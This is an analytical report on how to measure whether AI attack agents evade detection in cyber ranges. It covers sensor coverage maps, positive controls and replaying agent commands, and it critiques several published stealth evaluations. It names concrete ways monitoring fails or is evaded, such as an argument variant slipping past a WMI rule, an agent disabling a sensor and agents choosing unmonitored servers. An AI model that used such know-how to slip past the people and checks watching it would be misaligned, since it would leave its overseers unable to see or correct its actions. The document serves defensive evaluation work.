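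The automatic responses accounted for about 99 per cent of all the blocks after the baseline attacks. An evaluator would have learned very little about these responses by reading and testing every detection rule. Defender contained essentially only the account that NodeZero took over first, and not the administrator accounts that NodeZero used later. A coverage map should therefore record which account ran each test and which part of the product responded.

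The variation also affects comparisons between AI agents. If two agents each attack the range once and the second triggers nine times as many containment events, the difference could be due to the agent or the date. Alternating the agents over several days and repeating the baseline attack would help separate the two effects.

### Expiry dates and repeated checks

Because a product can change this quickly, each result in a coverage map needs a date and an expiry point. A result for a logging tool that runs entirely inside the range, with updates turned off, can stay valid until someone changes the configuration. A month-old result for a product that its maker manages over the internet may already be wrong. The containment counts suggest that results for automatic responses should expire after the agent run for which the evaluator collected them.

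Vendors sometimes announce changes that will make a coverage test result out of date. On 1 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender would stop recording one type of event for SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, from 1 July. Any detection rule that searched for this event would then return nothing. If an evaluator had confirmed in June that such a rule worked, that entry in the coverage map would have been wrong in July, even though nobody had changed the range. Microsoft recommended searching instead for connections on port 445, which SMB normally uses.

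Alerts can also disappear while the underlying records continue. In April 2026, Microsoft made generally available a set of built-in rules that suppress alerts from common harmless activity. These rules could stop a positive control from raising an alert if it resembles routine administrative work.

Running a few positive controls before and after the agent's run can catch changes like these. For the file server, one scheduled task and one file upload might be enough. If both controls work before and after, the sensors probably worked during the run, although they could have failed temporarily. If a control works before the run and fails afterwards, the evaluator can't tell from the controls alone when the sensor stopped. The map's entries for that sensor should revert to "untested" for the run until the logs show when it failed.

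The first set of controls can disturb the run. A test alert raises a machine's risk score in Defender, which may then contain the agent's account sooner than it otherwise would. Before the agent starts, the evaluator therefore has to clear the test alerts, check the risk scores and release any isolated machines. Prinos and Brush had to release contained accounts by hand because Defender offered no automatic way to do it. If the evaluator forgot to release an account, the agent might be unable to reach the file server, and its failure would look like a lack of skill.

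The second set has to run before anyone restores the snapshots, because restoring them would repair a sensor the agent had disabled, and the control would then pass. If the control fails on the unrestored machine, the attacker-side log may contain the command that turned the sensor off.

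## How published AI evaluations have measured detection

Evaluators of AI attackers use the word "detected" for several different outcomes. To interpret a detection figure, a reader needs to know which sensors observed the agent, what the evaluators counted as a detection and whether anyone had tested the sensors first. These details vary so much between published evaluations that two similar percentages can describe unrelated things.

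### Two alerting systems in one cloud exercise

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used AI models to attack a copy of its own research platform. The copy was hosted in Amazon's cloud and held no real data. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

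The staff used the models in three ways. A coding agent read the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model by hand and approved each action. Only the last two methods could have set off alerts, because a network's sensors can't record the reading of source code. Both found a previously unknown misconfiguration that gave an ordinary user access to other people's workloads and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

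AISI reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on another identity's permissions). The advanced system combines a lightweight sensor on the hosts with scans of the cloud environment that need no software on the machines.

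The other system's alerts show that the agent did things a commercial monitoring product could recognise as abnormal, and that the basic system failed to report them. If AISI had installed only the basic system, the exercise would have ended without an alert, and a reader could easily have mistaken this failure for stealth by the agent.

The contrast doesn't show why the basic system failed. The system may never have received the relevant logs, or it may have received them but had no matching rule. It may also have worked as intended, if its maker designed it for a narrower set of threats. These explanations call for different repairs, and AISI doesn't report a coverage test that could distinguish them.

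Such a test could be short. Before the agent started, someone could use a test account to request permissions it isn't entitled to, repeat the request 20 times, and then check the cloud provider's audit log and both monitoring systems. If the requests appeared in the audit log but not in the basic monitoring system, the likely fault would be a missing connection. If the basic system had the records but raised no alert, the result would be "logged only", and the lack of alerts from that system during the agent's run would be predictable.

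The advanced system's result is also not detailed enough to enter in a coverage map. AISI gives no denominator for "some" of the behaviour, and it doesn't say whether any of the five steps that did the damage triggered an alert, or which alerts came from the host sensor and which from the scans. The source of the alerts matters because a machine without the host sensor would have only the scans, and its coverage might be much weaker.

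AISI says the detection systems in the copy exactly mirror those on the live platform, so any gap the exercise finds probably exists on the live platform too. This makes the exercise more useful to AISI than a test in an artificial range. Background activity is harder to copy, and unexpected traffic that stands out in a staging environment with few users may blend in on a platform where researchers run experiments all day.

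### What Zero Energy's solve rate measures

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range. According to Zorz, it simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered Windows networks for corporate, management and research systems. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no Windows account. To solve the range, it has to recover the stored password hash of the research network's built-in administrator.

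Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. AISI says GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

These results establish that the range's automated endpoint protection didn't stop the models from reaching the goal, but not that it failed to detect them. Endpoint protection can raise alerts without stopping an attack, and Zero Energy had no security team or automated incident response to act on them. An agent could recover the hash while triggering hundreds of alerts. The 12 solves therefore can't be counted as undetected intrusions. A claim about stealth would need the alert records from each run and evidence that the endpoint protection could have flagged the actions involved.

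Zero Energy provides part of what AISI said it wanted after testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, when its ranges had no defensive tooling. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute hoped to simulate environments with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. With incident response in place, an alert could lead to the agent losing its access, so the solve rate would depend partly on detection.

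The range's sensor coverage would be hard to map. AISI planted no deliberate route to the goal, so an evaluator couldn't just test the sensors along an intended path. According to Zorz, the models also built and repaired their own tools and devised new techniques. A map based on published atomic tests would not cover these.

Because of a configuration mistake, the range's router let the model make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines as planned. Even sensors that worked well on those machines would have recorded little. A network sensor that identified machines by address might also have attributed the traffic to the wrong source. An evaluator who had tested only the sensors on the outward-facing machines would have learned almost nothing about detection in these runs.

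GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours. Positive controls before and after a run can miss a temporary sensor failure, so runs this long also need regular checks of each sensor's connection.

AISI also turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the range's virtual machines, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets. A credential-theft test in Zero Energy would show how the sensors respond with Credential Guard off. The result wouldn't apply to a company that has it on, where an attacker might have to carry out the theft differently.

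### Language models as judges of stealth

Some evaluators measure stealth without security sensors. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) had language models read a transcript of everything an agent did and judge whether it had been discreet. Both researchers had seen AI agents behave carelessly in real security work. One agent, for example, found a valid access key and copied it into a file upload, which left the key in the target's logs. Dawson and Wood turned 11 such incidents into 14 test scenarios, each with a deliberately vulnerable web application.

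In each scenario, the agent has to find the flaw and recover a hidden string of text. It can do this carefully or recklessly, and the instructions don't mention stealth. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) then read the full transcript alongside a rubric for that scenario, and the run fails if at least two of them find a lapse.

Dawson and Wood planned 560 runs across eight agent models but scored 771, because they repeated runs after technical errors and kept the valid originals. The agents solved 527 of the 771, and the judges passed 338 of those. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a "safe success rate" of 53.8 per cent.

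The researchers take this to mean that even the best model fails to operate stealthily in nearly half its runs, but the rate also counts every run in which the agent didn't solve the task. The table separates the two kinds of failure for four of the models, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved and passed | Share of all runs | Share of solved runs |
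|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 95 | 63 | 54% | 66% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 103 | 60 | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 44 | 24 | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 47 | 40 | 35% | 85% |

Trinity ties for last place on the published measure but ranks first when only solved runs are counted. The solved-run comparison isn't entirely fair, since Trinity may have solved mainly the scenarios where avoiding detection is easy. Every run in one scenario was a safe success, while four other scenarios had none. Adding or removing a couple of scenarios could therefore change the overall figures considerably.

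A sensor could also have detected an agent that the judges passed. In one scenario, an account that should only be able to read a list of users can also change it. Trinity demonstrated the flaw by creating a harmless test user, and all three judges passed the run. GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote the roles of existing users and then deleted all five users, and all three judges failed it. The judges were right to treat the runs differently by the standards of a hired tester, who mustn't damage a client's system. But both agents sent write requests from an account that was supposed to be read-only, so an alert rule for such requests would have fired on both.

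Dawson and Wood define six kinds of lapse, and only one is directly about setting off defensive systems. Some of the applications have rate limits but there are no other defences to set off, so the judges look for this lapse in patterns such as rapid, repetitive requests. They can also read the agent's stated reasoning, which no sensor in a real network would record. StealthBench is therefore better described as a test of professional care than of detectability.

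As with sensors, the judges' ability to detect lapses needs to be established first. All three judges agreed on 88 per cent of the transcripts, which shows that they apply the rubrics consistently. As Dawson and Wood acknowledge, consistent judges can still be wrong, and all three are also among the eight models under test. A positive control would be to mix transcripts of known lapses with clean ones and count how many of the lapses the judges identify. Dawson and Wood leave validation by human experts and a comparison between the judges and EDR products to future work.

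### A defender that reads Sysmon records

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used real telemetry and had a language model interpret it. The range has two Windows servers that record events with Sysmon. Claude Opus 4.7 acts as an attacker, a defender that reads the Sysmon records, and a judge.

In each round, the attacker acts and the defender searches a one-minute window of events for signs of an intrusion. If the defender finds any, it submits a claim with its evidence. The judge scores the evidence from 0 to 100 against what the attacker actually did, and a score of 75 or more counts as a detection. After a detection, the judge disregards the results of that round's attack and bars the attacker from repeating the blocked actions, but the attacker keeps what it learned while exploring the machine.

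Zheng and Zhu tested three versions of the defender.

| Defender | Detection rules | Contents of the logs | Extra information | Detection rate | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Attack and ordinary activity | None | 3.3% | 47.8% |
| Medium | Four | Attack only | None | 31.4% | 3.8% |
| High | Four | Attack only | The attacker's known techniques and earlier detections | 49.1% | 2.7% |

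The four rules cover suspicious parent processes, Registry changes that help an intruder keep access, new programs in system or startup folders, and connections on unusual ports. They are a tiny fraction of what a company's SIEM would normally run. The researchers added the rules between the low and medium versions but also removed the ordinary activity from the logs, so the rise from 3.3 to 31.4 per cent can't be credited to the rules alone.

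Removing ordinary activity also changes what counts as a false alert. If the logs contain only the attack, a false alert is presumably a claim whose evidence the judge found too weak, since it can hardly concern an innocent user. The low rates for the medium and high versions are therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms a similar defender would raise on a busy network.

The denominator of the detection rate is also unclear. Zheng and Zhu define the rate as a share of all rounds, but say elsewhere that they exclude rounds in which the defender stayed silent. The numbers fit the definition better. If silent rounds were excluded, each remaining round would contain either a correct or a false claim, and the two rates would add up to about 100 per cent, but for the medium defender they add up to 35 per cent.

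A detection rate per round also looks lower than a rate per attack. If the medium defender had a 31.4 per cent chance of detecting each round independently, it would detect at least one round of a four-round attack about 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.686⁴). The rounds aren't independent, because the attacker learns from the judge why the defender caught it and changes its plan, but the share of attacks that went unnoticed was probably still far below two-thirds.

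A coverage test could have helped explain a missed detection in one published run against the medium defender. The defender detected a suspicious Registry change in the first round, so at least some Registry logging worked. In the second round, the attacker created a scheduled task with schtasks.exe, and the round counted as undetected. Sysmon can record both the command and the task's new Registry entries, but it might have been set to ignore the part of the Registry that holds scheduled tasks, or the rule might not have covered that part. The records could also have fallen outside the one-minute window, or the language model could have received them all and dismissed them.

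Running the same command on an idle server would have narrowed down the cause in minutes. If Sysmon recorded nothing, the gap would be in the logging, and better reasoning by the defender could not have fixed it. If the right records appeared, the evaluator could give them to the defender several times and see how often it recognised the attack.

Zheng and Zhu built their attacker's 775 actions from Atomic Red Team, so they already had most of what they needed to test their sensors beforehand, but they report using the actions only for the attack. Without such a test, readers can't tell how much the 31.4 per cent detection rate reflects the limits of Sysmon's settings, the four rules, the defender's reasoning or the judge's threshold. The researchers also suggest that a conventional set of Sigma rules would match this rate in the same environment, with more false alerts. They didn't measure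 this, but running the Atomic Red Team library with those rules loaded would have provided some evidence.

The detection rate also depends on the attacker. Against the same medium defender, Aurora, an attack system that follows a fixed script, was detected in about 72 per cent of rounds by the researchers' measure. The rate was about 40 per cent for PentestGPT, which relies on a person to enter its commands, and about 32 per cent for Claude Code. The figures are best used for comparisons like these, because the sensors and the definition of detection stayed the same. However, an attacker could still have a lower rate because it happened to rely on actions Sysmon wasn't recording.

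### Ranges with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders that could change a machine's settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. They compared how far an AI attacker got with and without these defenders.

On MHBench, an open-source range platform, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100 per cent to zero in both a 6-host and a 30-host network under the most effective defensive arrangement. In a commercial range that simulates a military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 hosts when unopposed and none when a defender was present. The defence was less successful in a simulated company network, where the attacker compromised 45 per cent fewer hosts and progressed about three times more slowly.

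These figures count flags and compromised hosts, which a defender can reduce without detecting anything. If the defender fixes a weakness before the attacker arrives, the attack fails and the score is the same as if the defender had spotted the intrusion at once and cut it off.

A defender can also detect an attacker quickly and still fail to protect the network. On the company network, the smaller model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace the network's credentials and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

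A coverage map made before a run can also become wrong if the defender is able to change the range. A "no record" cell may be wrong after the defender switches on extra logging, and an "alerted" cell may be wrong after it breaks the connection between a server and the SIEM. The evaluator would have to log the defender's changes alongside the attacker's actions and repeat the relevant tests before restoring the machines.

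In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen used sensors for a different purpose, to verify how far each attacking model got. Eighteen models attacked a defended Windows network, and the evaluators checked their progress against network traffic, security logs, intrusion-detection sensors and the attacker's transcript, so that a model could not earn credit for a break-in it falsely reported.

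Here the evaluator requires evidence of progress, so a sensor that misses the agent's actions could make the agent look less capable than it is, because the evaluator might reject a real success for lack of proof. In a test of stealth, missing records have the opposite effect and make the agent look more capable. The transcript provides some protection, but a coverage test would still help to show which stages of an attack the logs could confirm.

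### Why the stealth figures can't be compared

The table shows what each headline figure counts. The StealthBench row gives the best model's result, and the ZERO-APT row gives the medium defender's result.

| Evaluation | What observed the agent | What counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cloud exercise | Two commercial monitoring systems | Activity flagged as a security event or anomaly | None flagged by one system, some by the other |
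| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | Recovery of the administrator's password hash | GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12 runs |
| StealthBench | Three language models reading transcripts | Runs solved without a lapse under the rubric | 53.8% of runs |
| ZERO-APT | Sysmon, four rules and a language model | Evidence that satisfied a judge | 31.4% of rounds |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | AI defenders | Flags captured or hosts compromised | 0 to 55% attacker success with a defender |

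Subtracting ZERO-APT's 31.4 per cent from 100 does not show that its attacker was stealthier than every model in StealthBench, because ZERO-APT's figure is a share of rounds and StealthBench's scores are shares of whole runs. Failing to solve the task also lowers a StealthBench score, while a ZERO-APT attacker that accomplishes nothing in a round can still go undetected. An action such as creating a test user could pass StealthBench's rubric and still leave records that ZERO-APT's defender would flag.

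GPT-5.6 Sol had a safe success rate of 35 per cent in StealthBench and an average success rate of 51 per cent on a set of "evasion" challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the criteria for success differ. The StealthBench score may also understate what the model can do, because Dawson and Wood had to turn off its reasoning to make it work with their software.

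Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra an evasion score of 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Plausibly, evading detection matters little in a range where nobody responds to alerts, and other skills made the difference. Irregular's challenges may also differ from Zero Energy, possibly testing kinds of evasion that the range doesn't require.

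The agents' instructions also differ. StealthBench's prompts don't mention stealth, and the agents in Zero Energy received only their objective. ZERO-APT's attacker gets an explanation each time the defender catches it. An agent that has no reason to avoid alerts may trigger many it could have avoided, so its alert count is poor evidence of how stealthy it could be. Asking for stealth can also change which models take part. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for security work accepted it.

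Dawson and Wood propose comparing judges with EDR products, which would be a good way to connect two of these measures. An evaluator could run one agent in a range with an EDR product, save both the transcript and the telemetry, and compare the judges' verdict on each action with the product's response. If the judges flag an action but the product raises no alert, the evaluator needs a positive control for that implementation, run on the same host, to interpret the disagreement. If the control raised an alert, the product may have missed a variation of something it can normally detect. If the control left no record, the product was already unable to detect that implementation.

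## How a coverage map should limit a claim of non-detection

Suppose an AI agent has finished its run and the range's sensors raised no alerts. The evaluator then matches each action in the complete log of the run to the coverage map from earlier tests, because an action can count as evidence that the agent avoided an alert only if a similar action raised one in a test.

### Matching actions to the map

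The evaluator first divides the log into actions. One command can contain several actions, such as compressing a folder and then uploading it. Ten commands might be one action if the first nine had typing errors. The evaluator should write down the rule for dividing them before the run, because splitting one unnoticed action into five makes the agent look stealthier. Commands that had no effect are usually excluded, since there was nothing to detect. Failed logins should stay in, because the attempt itself normally leaves a record.

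Each action then has to be identified by its implementation, machine, account and time, not just its ATT&CK number. If the rules detect only two of a technique's eight implementations, as in Feffer's example, an agent that used one of the other six would match the technique even though no working rule covered its action.

Most automatic labelling tools identify only the technique, and they make mistakes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on language models and honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders), cites a study in which GPT-4 chose the right technique for about 72 per cent of log entries. At that rate, five or six of 20 actions would have the wrong label. Current models probably do better, but the survey also quotes researchers who call the process subjective, and a better model can't resolve disagreements between experts. It is safer for two people to label the actions independently,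 without seeing the results in the map. Someone who knows that schtasks.exe "alerted" and WMI was "logged only" may be tempted to pick the label that gives the more striking finding.

Scripts are harder to label because when the agent writes and runs a Python script, the log may contain one command for dozens of actions. Trace2ATT&CK, described in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, reconstructs what a command shell and all its descendant processes did during a period that someone has already identified as an attack. This works only for activity that left telemetry, so the evaluator should also save the text of every script the agent writes.

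An action often has several cells in the map, one for each sensor. For a claim about the whole range, the action counts as "alerted" if any sensor alerted on the matching test. If no sensor alerted but the evaluator left at least one untested, the action counts as "untested". Otherwise, it counts as "logged only" if at least one sensor recorded the test and "no record" if none did. A claim about a single product should use only that product's cells.

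The test conditions also have to match the agent's. If the test ran with administrator rights and the agent had only ordinary user rights, the evaluator should count the action as "untested".

### A run of 20 actions

Here is the result for an invented run in which the agent carried out 20 actions and the range raised no alerts.

| Result of the matching test | Agent's actions | What the lack of an alert could mean |
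|---|---|---|
| Alerted | 6 | The agent's version escaped the rule, or the sensor wasn't working normally |
| Logged only | 5 | No rule was likely to fire, whatever the agent's skill |
| No record | 4 | The sensors probably couldn't observe the action |
| Untested | 5 | Unknown |

"No alerts from 20 actions" accurately describes this run, but only six of the actions are relevant to whether the agent avoided working alerts. For another nine, the evaluator's own undisguised test raised no alert either. The last five could belong in any of the other rows.

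To check a claim that the agent left no trace, the evaluator can search the logs for the 11 of 20 actions that left records in the tests (the six that alerted and the five that were "logged only"). If nine of them appear, an agent that raised no alerts still left records that an investigator could find.

A count also gives every action equal weight. The four "no record" actions might include the theft of the administrator's password, without which the attack would have failed. The evaluator should therefore list the steps the attack depended on and give the result for each. The evaluator should also separately note any action that the range blocked without raising an alert, since a blocked action isn't a successful evasion.

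### How much six missing alerts can show

The sensors might have missed the six actions by chance. To judge how likely that is, the evaluator needs to know how often the matching tests raise alerts. Suppose each of the six tests raised an alert in all 10 repeats.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails here. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and ten identical results have none, so it gives a reliability of 100 per cent with a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn people who evaluate language models about this problem, which is common when a test has few questions and a model gets them all right.

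A better approach is to ask how unreliable the alert could be and still have a reasonable chance of passing all ten repeats. If it fires with probability p each time, independently, it fires ten times in a row with probability p¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

If the true probability were below 0.74, ten alerts in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so 0.74 is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound. Engineers use the same calculation for products that pass every test, which *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* calls a "success run". Bowyer and colleagues consider this kind of exact interval somewhat too cautious and prefer alternatives, including a Bayesian method that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. Here that method gives 0.76, so the choice hardly matters. A single failure has a larger effect,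 because nine alerts in ten repeats lower the bound to about 0.61.

At a reliability of 0.74, the chance of missing one action is about 0.26. If the agent's actions were as visible as the tests, and the sensors' failures were independent, the chance of missing all six would be at most about 0.26⁶, or 0.0003. (An evaluator who wants 95 per cent confidence that all six bounds hold at once has to lower each to about 0.62, which raises the result to 0.003.)

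Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for six missing alerts. But that doesn't mean the agent was stealthy, because the assumption of independence may be wrong.

Nuclear engineers have long worried about the same assumption. A power station has spare pumps so that one can fail safely, but a shared cause can disable them all. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes several ways to model this in its risk assessment handbook. The simplest, the beta factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that disable the whole group. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000.

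Using different equipment doesn't always remove a shared cause of failure. The handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. In a range, six alerts for six techniques on four machines may similarly all depend on one SIEM, and if it stops receiving logs, all six disappear.

If there were a 5 per cent chance of such a failure during the agent's run, the chance of six missing alerts would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or about 0.05, which is more than 150 times the earlier figure. The table shows the results for other numbers of repeats, assuming every repeat raised an alert.

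| Repeats of each test | Lower bound on reliability | Chance of missing all six, if independent | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.0003 | 0.050 |
| 59 | 0.95 | Less than 0.0000001 | 0.050 |

The first few repeats change the last column a lot, but repeats beyond about ten barely change it, and the evaluator's time is then better spent on ruling out a shared failure. The evaluator can do this by running positive controls before and after the agent's run, or by looking for records of the six actions in the SIEM. If those records arrived on time, the logging was working, and only a fault in the rules or the alerting could have affected all six.

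If these checks reduced the chance of a shared failure to 0.5 per cent, the chance of missing all six alerts would fall to about the same figure. Suppose the evaluator thought before the run that there was a 10 per cent chance that the agent would use methods the six rules can't detect. After all six alerts fail to appear, that chance rises to about 69 per cent if a shared failure had a 5 per cent chance, and to about 95 per cent if it had a 0.5 per cent chance. The starting figures are invented, but the example shows how much the case for stealth can depend on a few easy checks of the logging.

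The agent's actions may not be independent either. If four of the six were the same schtasks.exe command on the same workstation, a rule that missed the first would probably miss the rest. Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in reading tests, where several questions about one passage aren't independent evidence. The evaluator should therefore report both the number of actions and the number of different map cells they matched.

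### Replaying the agent's actions

The remaining possibilities are that the agent's actions were harder to detect than the tests or that something was wrong with the sensors during the run. The evaluator can often tell which by replaying the agent's recorded commands on a restored copy of the range.

Asking the agent to repeat the attack would not answer the question, because the agent might do something different. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents for financial work, distinguishes a live rerun, in which both the agent's behaviour and its tools' responses can change, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter fixes the environment or sets the tools' responses in advance. To test sensors, the evaluator also has to fix the agent's behaviour by running the saved commands without the model.

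*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses this method to compare four sets of permission rules for AI agents. The experimenters let the model choose a request once, then sent that request under each set of rules. Before every replay, they reset the service and repeated the earlier steps so that each comparison began from an equivalent state. An evaluator in a cyber range should also reset the environment and repeat the earlier steps, because the agent's eighth action may need the password it stole in its third.

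An exact copy of the commands may not work because process numbers, session keys and temporary file names change whenever a machine restarts. The evaluator has to substitute new values and list the changes. The replay should also keep the original delays between commands, since some rules have time limits.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that two runs can match in their printed output, their database changes or the hidden state that later steps need, and that a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others. The study compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs. The difference between them was large when the printed text had to match exactly, but most of it disappeared when the comparison used the final database state and the task checker's result. In a cyber range, a different timestamp in the output is harmless, but a different parent process can ruin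 the replay even if the output is identical, because many detection rules check the parent process.

For each of the six actions, the evaluator runs the standard test and the agent's version in separate fresh copies of the range, so that an alert from one can't suppress an alert from the other. There are four possible results.

| Standard test | Agent's action, replayed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
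| Alert | No alert | The agent's implementation escaped the rule |
| No alert | No alert | The sensor or its rule is now blind to both |
| Alert | Alert | An outage, a delay or different conditions affected the original run |
| No alert | Alert | The rule detects the agent's version but not the test, and the original alert is still unexplained |

Only the first result supports a claim that the agent got past a working rule. One missing alert could be chance, so the replay is worth repeating. If the replayed action raises no alert in 10 attempts, the earlier calculation, applied in reverse, gives an upper bound of about 0.26 on its chance of being detected, compared with a lower bound of 0.74 for the test.

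If neither action raises an alert, something has changed since the evaluator made the map, because the standard test used to raise one. The saved telemetry may show whether the change came before or after the agent's run. Until the evaluator knows which, the action should count as "untested".

If both actions raise alerts, the evaluator should first check the original records for a late or throttled event. The product may also have changed between the two runs. For example, an EDR product that sends suspicious files to its maker could have uploaded the agent's tool during the original run and begun detecting it by the time of the replay. Running the replay sooner makes this less likely.

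An action may also raise an alert on replay because the agent had disabled the sensor during the original run. To check, the evaluator can replay the action twice, once on its own and once after all the agent's earlier commands. If it raises an alert only on its own, one of the earlier commands probably suppressed the alert. The evaluator can then remove those commands one at a time to find which one. Stopping a logging service is more serious than evading a detection rule, and the evaluator would miss it by replaying only the single action.

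Suppose the replays show that three of the six actions got past their rules, one now raises no alert in either version, and two raise alerts that were missing from the original run. The evaluator can then claim that the agent got past working rules in three of its 20 actions. This claim is much narrower than "no alerts from 20 actions", but much better supported.

Replays can't show how the agent would have responded to better sensors. If a replayed command is blocked, the real agent might have given up or tried another route, and the remaining recorded commands no longer represent what it would have done. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* handles this by giving the model one chance to recover after a refusal and leaving that step out of the comparison.

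### Whether the agent meant to avoid the alert

An agent can escape a detection rule without trying to. For example, an agent that types "-Class" instead of "-ClassName" will escape the Sigma rule for scheduled tasks created through WMI. It may have used the short form to evade the rule, or because it learned that form from examples. The commands and the telemetry would be identical in both cases.

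A comparison between runs is better evidence of intent. The evaluator could run the agent ten times on machines with a visible EDR product and ten times on machines without one. If the agent used schtasks.exe on the unprotected machines and switched to WMI whenever it found the product, it was probably responding to the monitoring. The agent's written reasoning may help explain the switch, but monitoring could have played a part even if the reasoning never mentions it.

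The same question applies to the actions marked "no record". An agent may have happened to attack a server whose audit logs were off, or it may have shown skill by checking the audit settings on three servers and then choosing the unmonitored one. The coverage map would show the same result in both cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations, describes human espionage groups that also used unmonitored devices at the edge of a network to avoid detection. The evaluator should search the agent's log for checks of the audit settings before attributing its route through a blind spot to luck.

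An accidental escape can harm a defender as much as a deliberate one, but the difference helps predict what will happen next. Correcting the WMI rule would probably stop an agent that escaped it by accident, while an agent that was looking for gaps might find another.

### Is a range with blind spots more realistic?

One could object that this testing makes a range less realistic. Companies forget to turn on logs and connect servers, so an agent that goes unnoticed in a badly monitored range may also go unnoticed in a badly monitored company.

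There is good evidence that real monitoring is poor. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises results from more than 338 million simulated attacks in the first half of 2026 on the networks of customers of Picus, a security-testing company. The average score for logging was 58 per cent and the score for alerts was 14 per cent. Log collection problems accounted for 41 per cent of detection rule failures. Picus sells this kind of testing, but US government exercises have found similar problems. In a 2024 advisory about one of its simulated attacks, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that the target organisation didn't collect or analyse its logs effectively. The organisation also relied on recognising known malicious activity, which made it harder to detect attackers who pursued the same aims by other methods.

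The objection holds when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would go unnoticed on a network with particular gaps. Those gaps then belong in the range. AISI's cloud exercise was realistic in this sense because its monitoring copied that of a live platform. But the result of such a test would depend on the network at least as much as on the agent. If the evaluator's own atomic tests also raised no alerts, a careless agent would have gone unnoticed as easily as a careful one, so the range can't show which of two models is stealthier.

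Gaps left by accident aren't necessarily typical either, because real networks vary a great deal. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when CISA's team staged attacks on a government agency and a water utility, it broke into both but found one much harder. CISA attributed this to differences in how the two organisations operated and used technology. A range whose builders forgot to connect the file server resembles some real networks, but nobody knows how many.

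Even weak monitoring may detect a long attack. If each of 20 actions independently had a 14 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.86²⁰). In practice, alerts are far from independent, because a company with a good rule on one server often has it on the rest, and the 14 per cent is Picus's average across many companies and kinds of attack. Still, it isn't safe to assume that 20 actions would raise no alerts at an average company.

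Conversely, a range with excellent sensors may understate the danger. An evaluator who turns on every log, loads every rule and removes ordinary activity will catch agents that most companies would miss. Zheng and Zhu even told their best-equipped defender that the attacker was a language model, which a company's security team wouldn't normally know.

An alert in a range may also overstate what a real security team would notice. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 per cent, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. *SEC536*, a SANS course description, reports a four-day attack by an AI agent on a company whose security team later said, "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." SANS is advertising a course and doesn't name the company, so this is weak evidence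 about how often teams overlook attacks despite alerts, but the problem is plausible because an agent that works slowly along several routes may trigger many minor alerts and no serious ones.

Evaluators can address both worries by reporting results for two sets of sensors, much as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported results with and without an AI defender. One set should be as complete as possible. The other should match a specified network or a product's default settings, including the gaps. If only the complete set raises alerts, the agent is detectable but many organisations would miss it. If neither set raises alerts, and the tests show that the complete set works, the result is more worrying.

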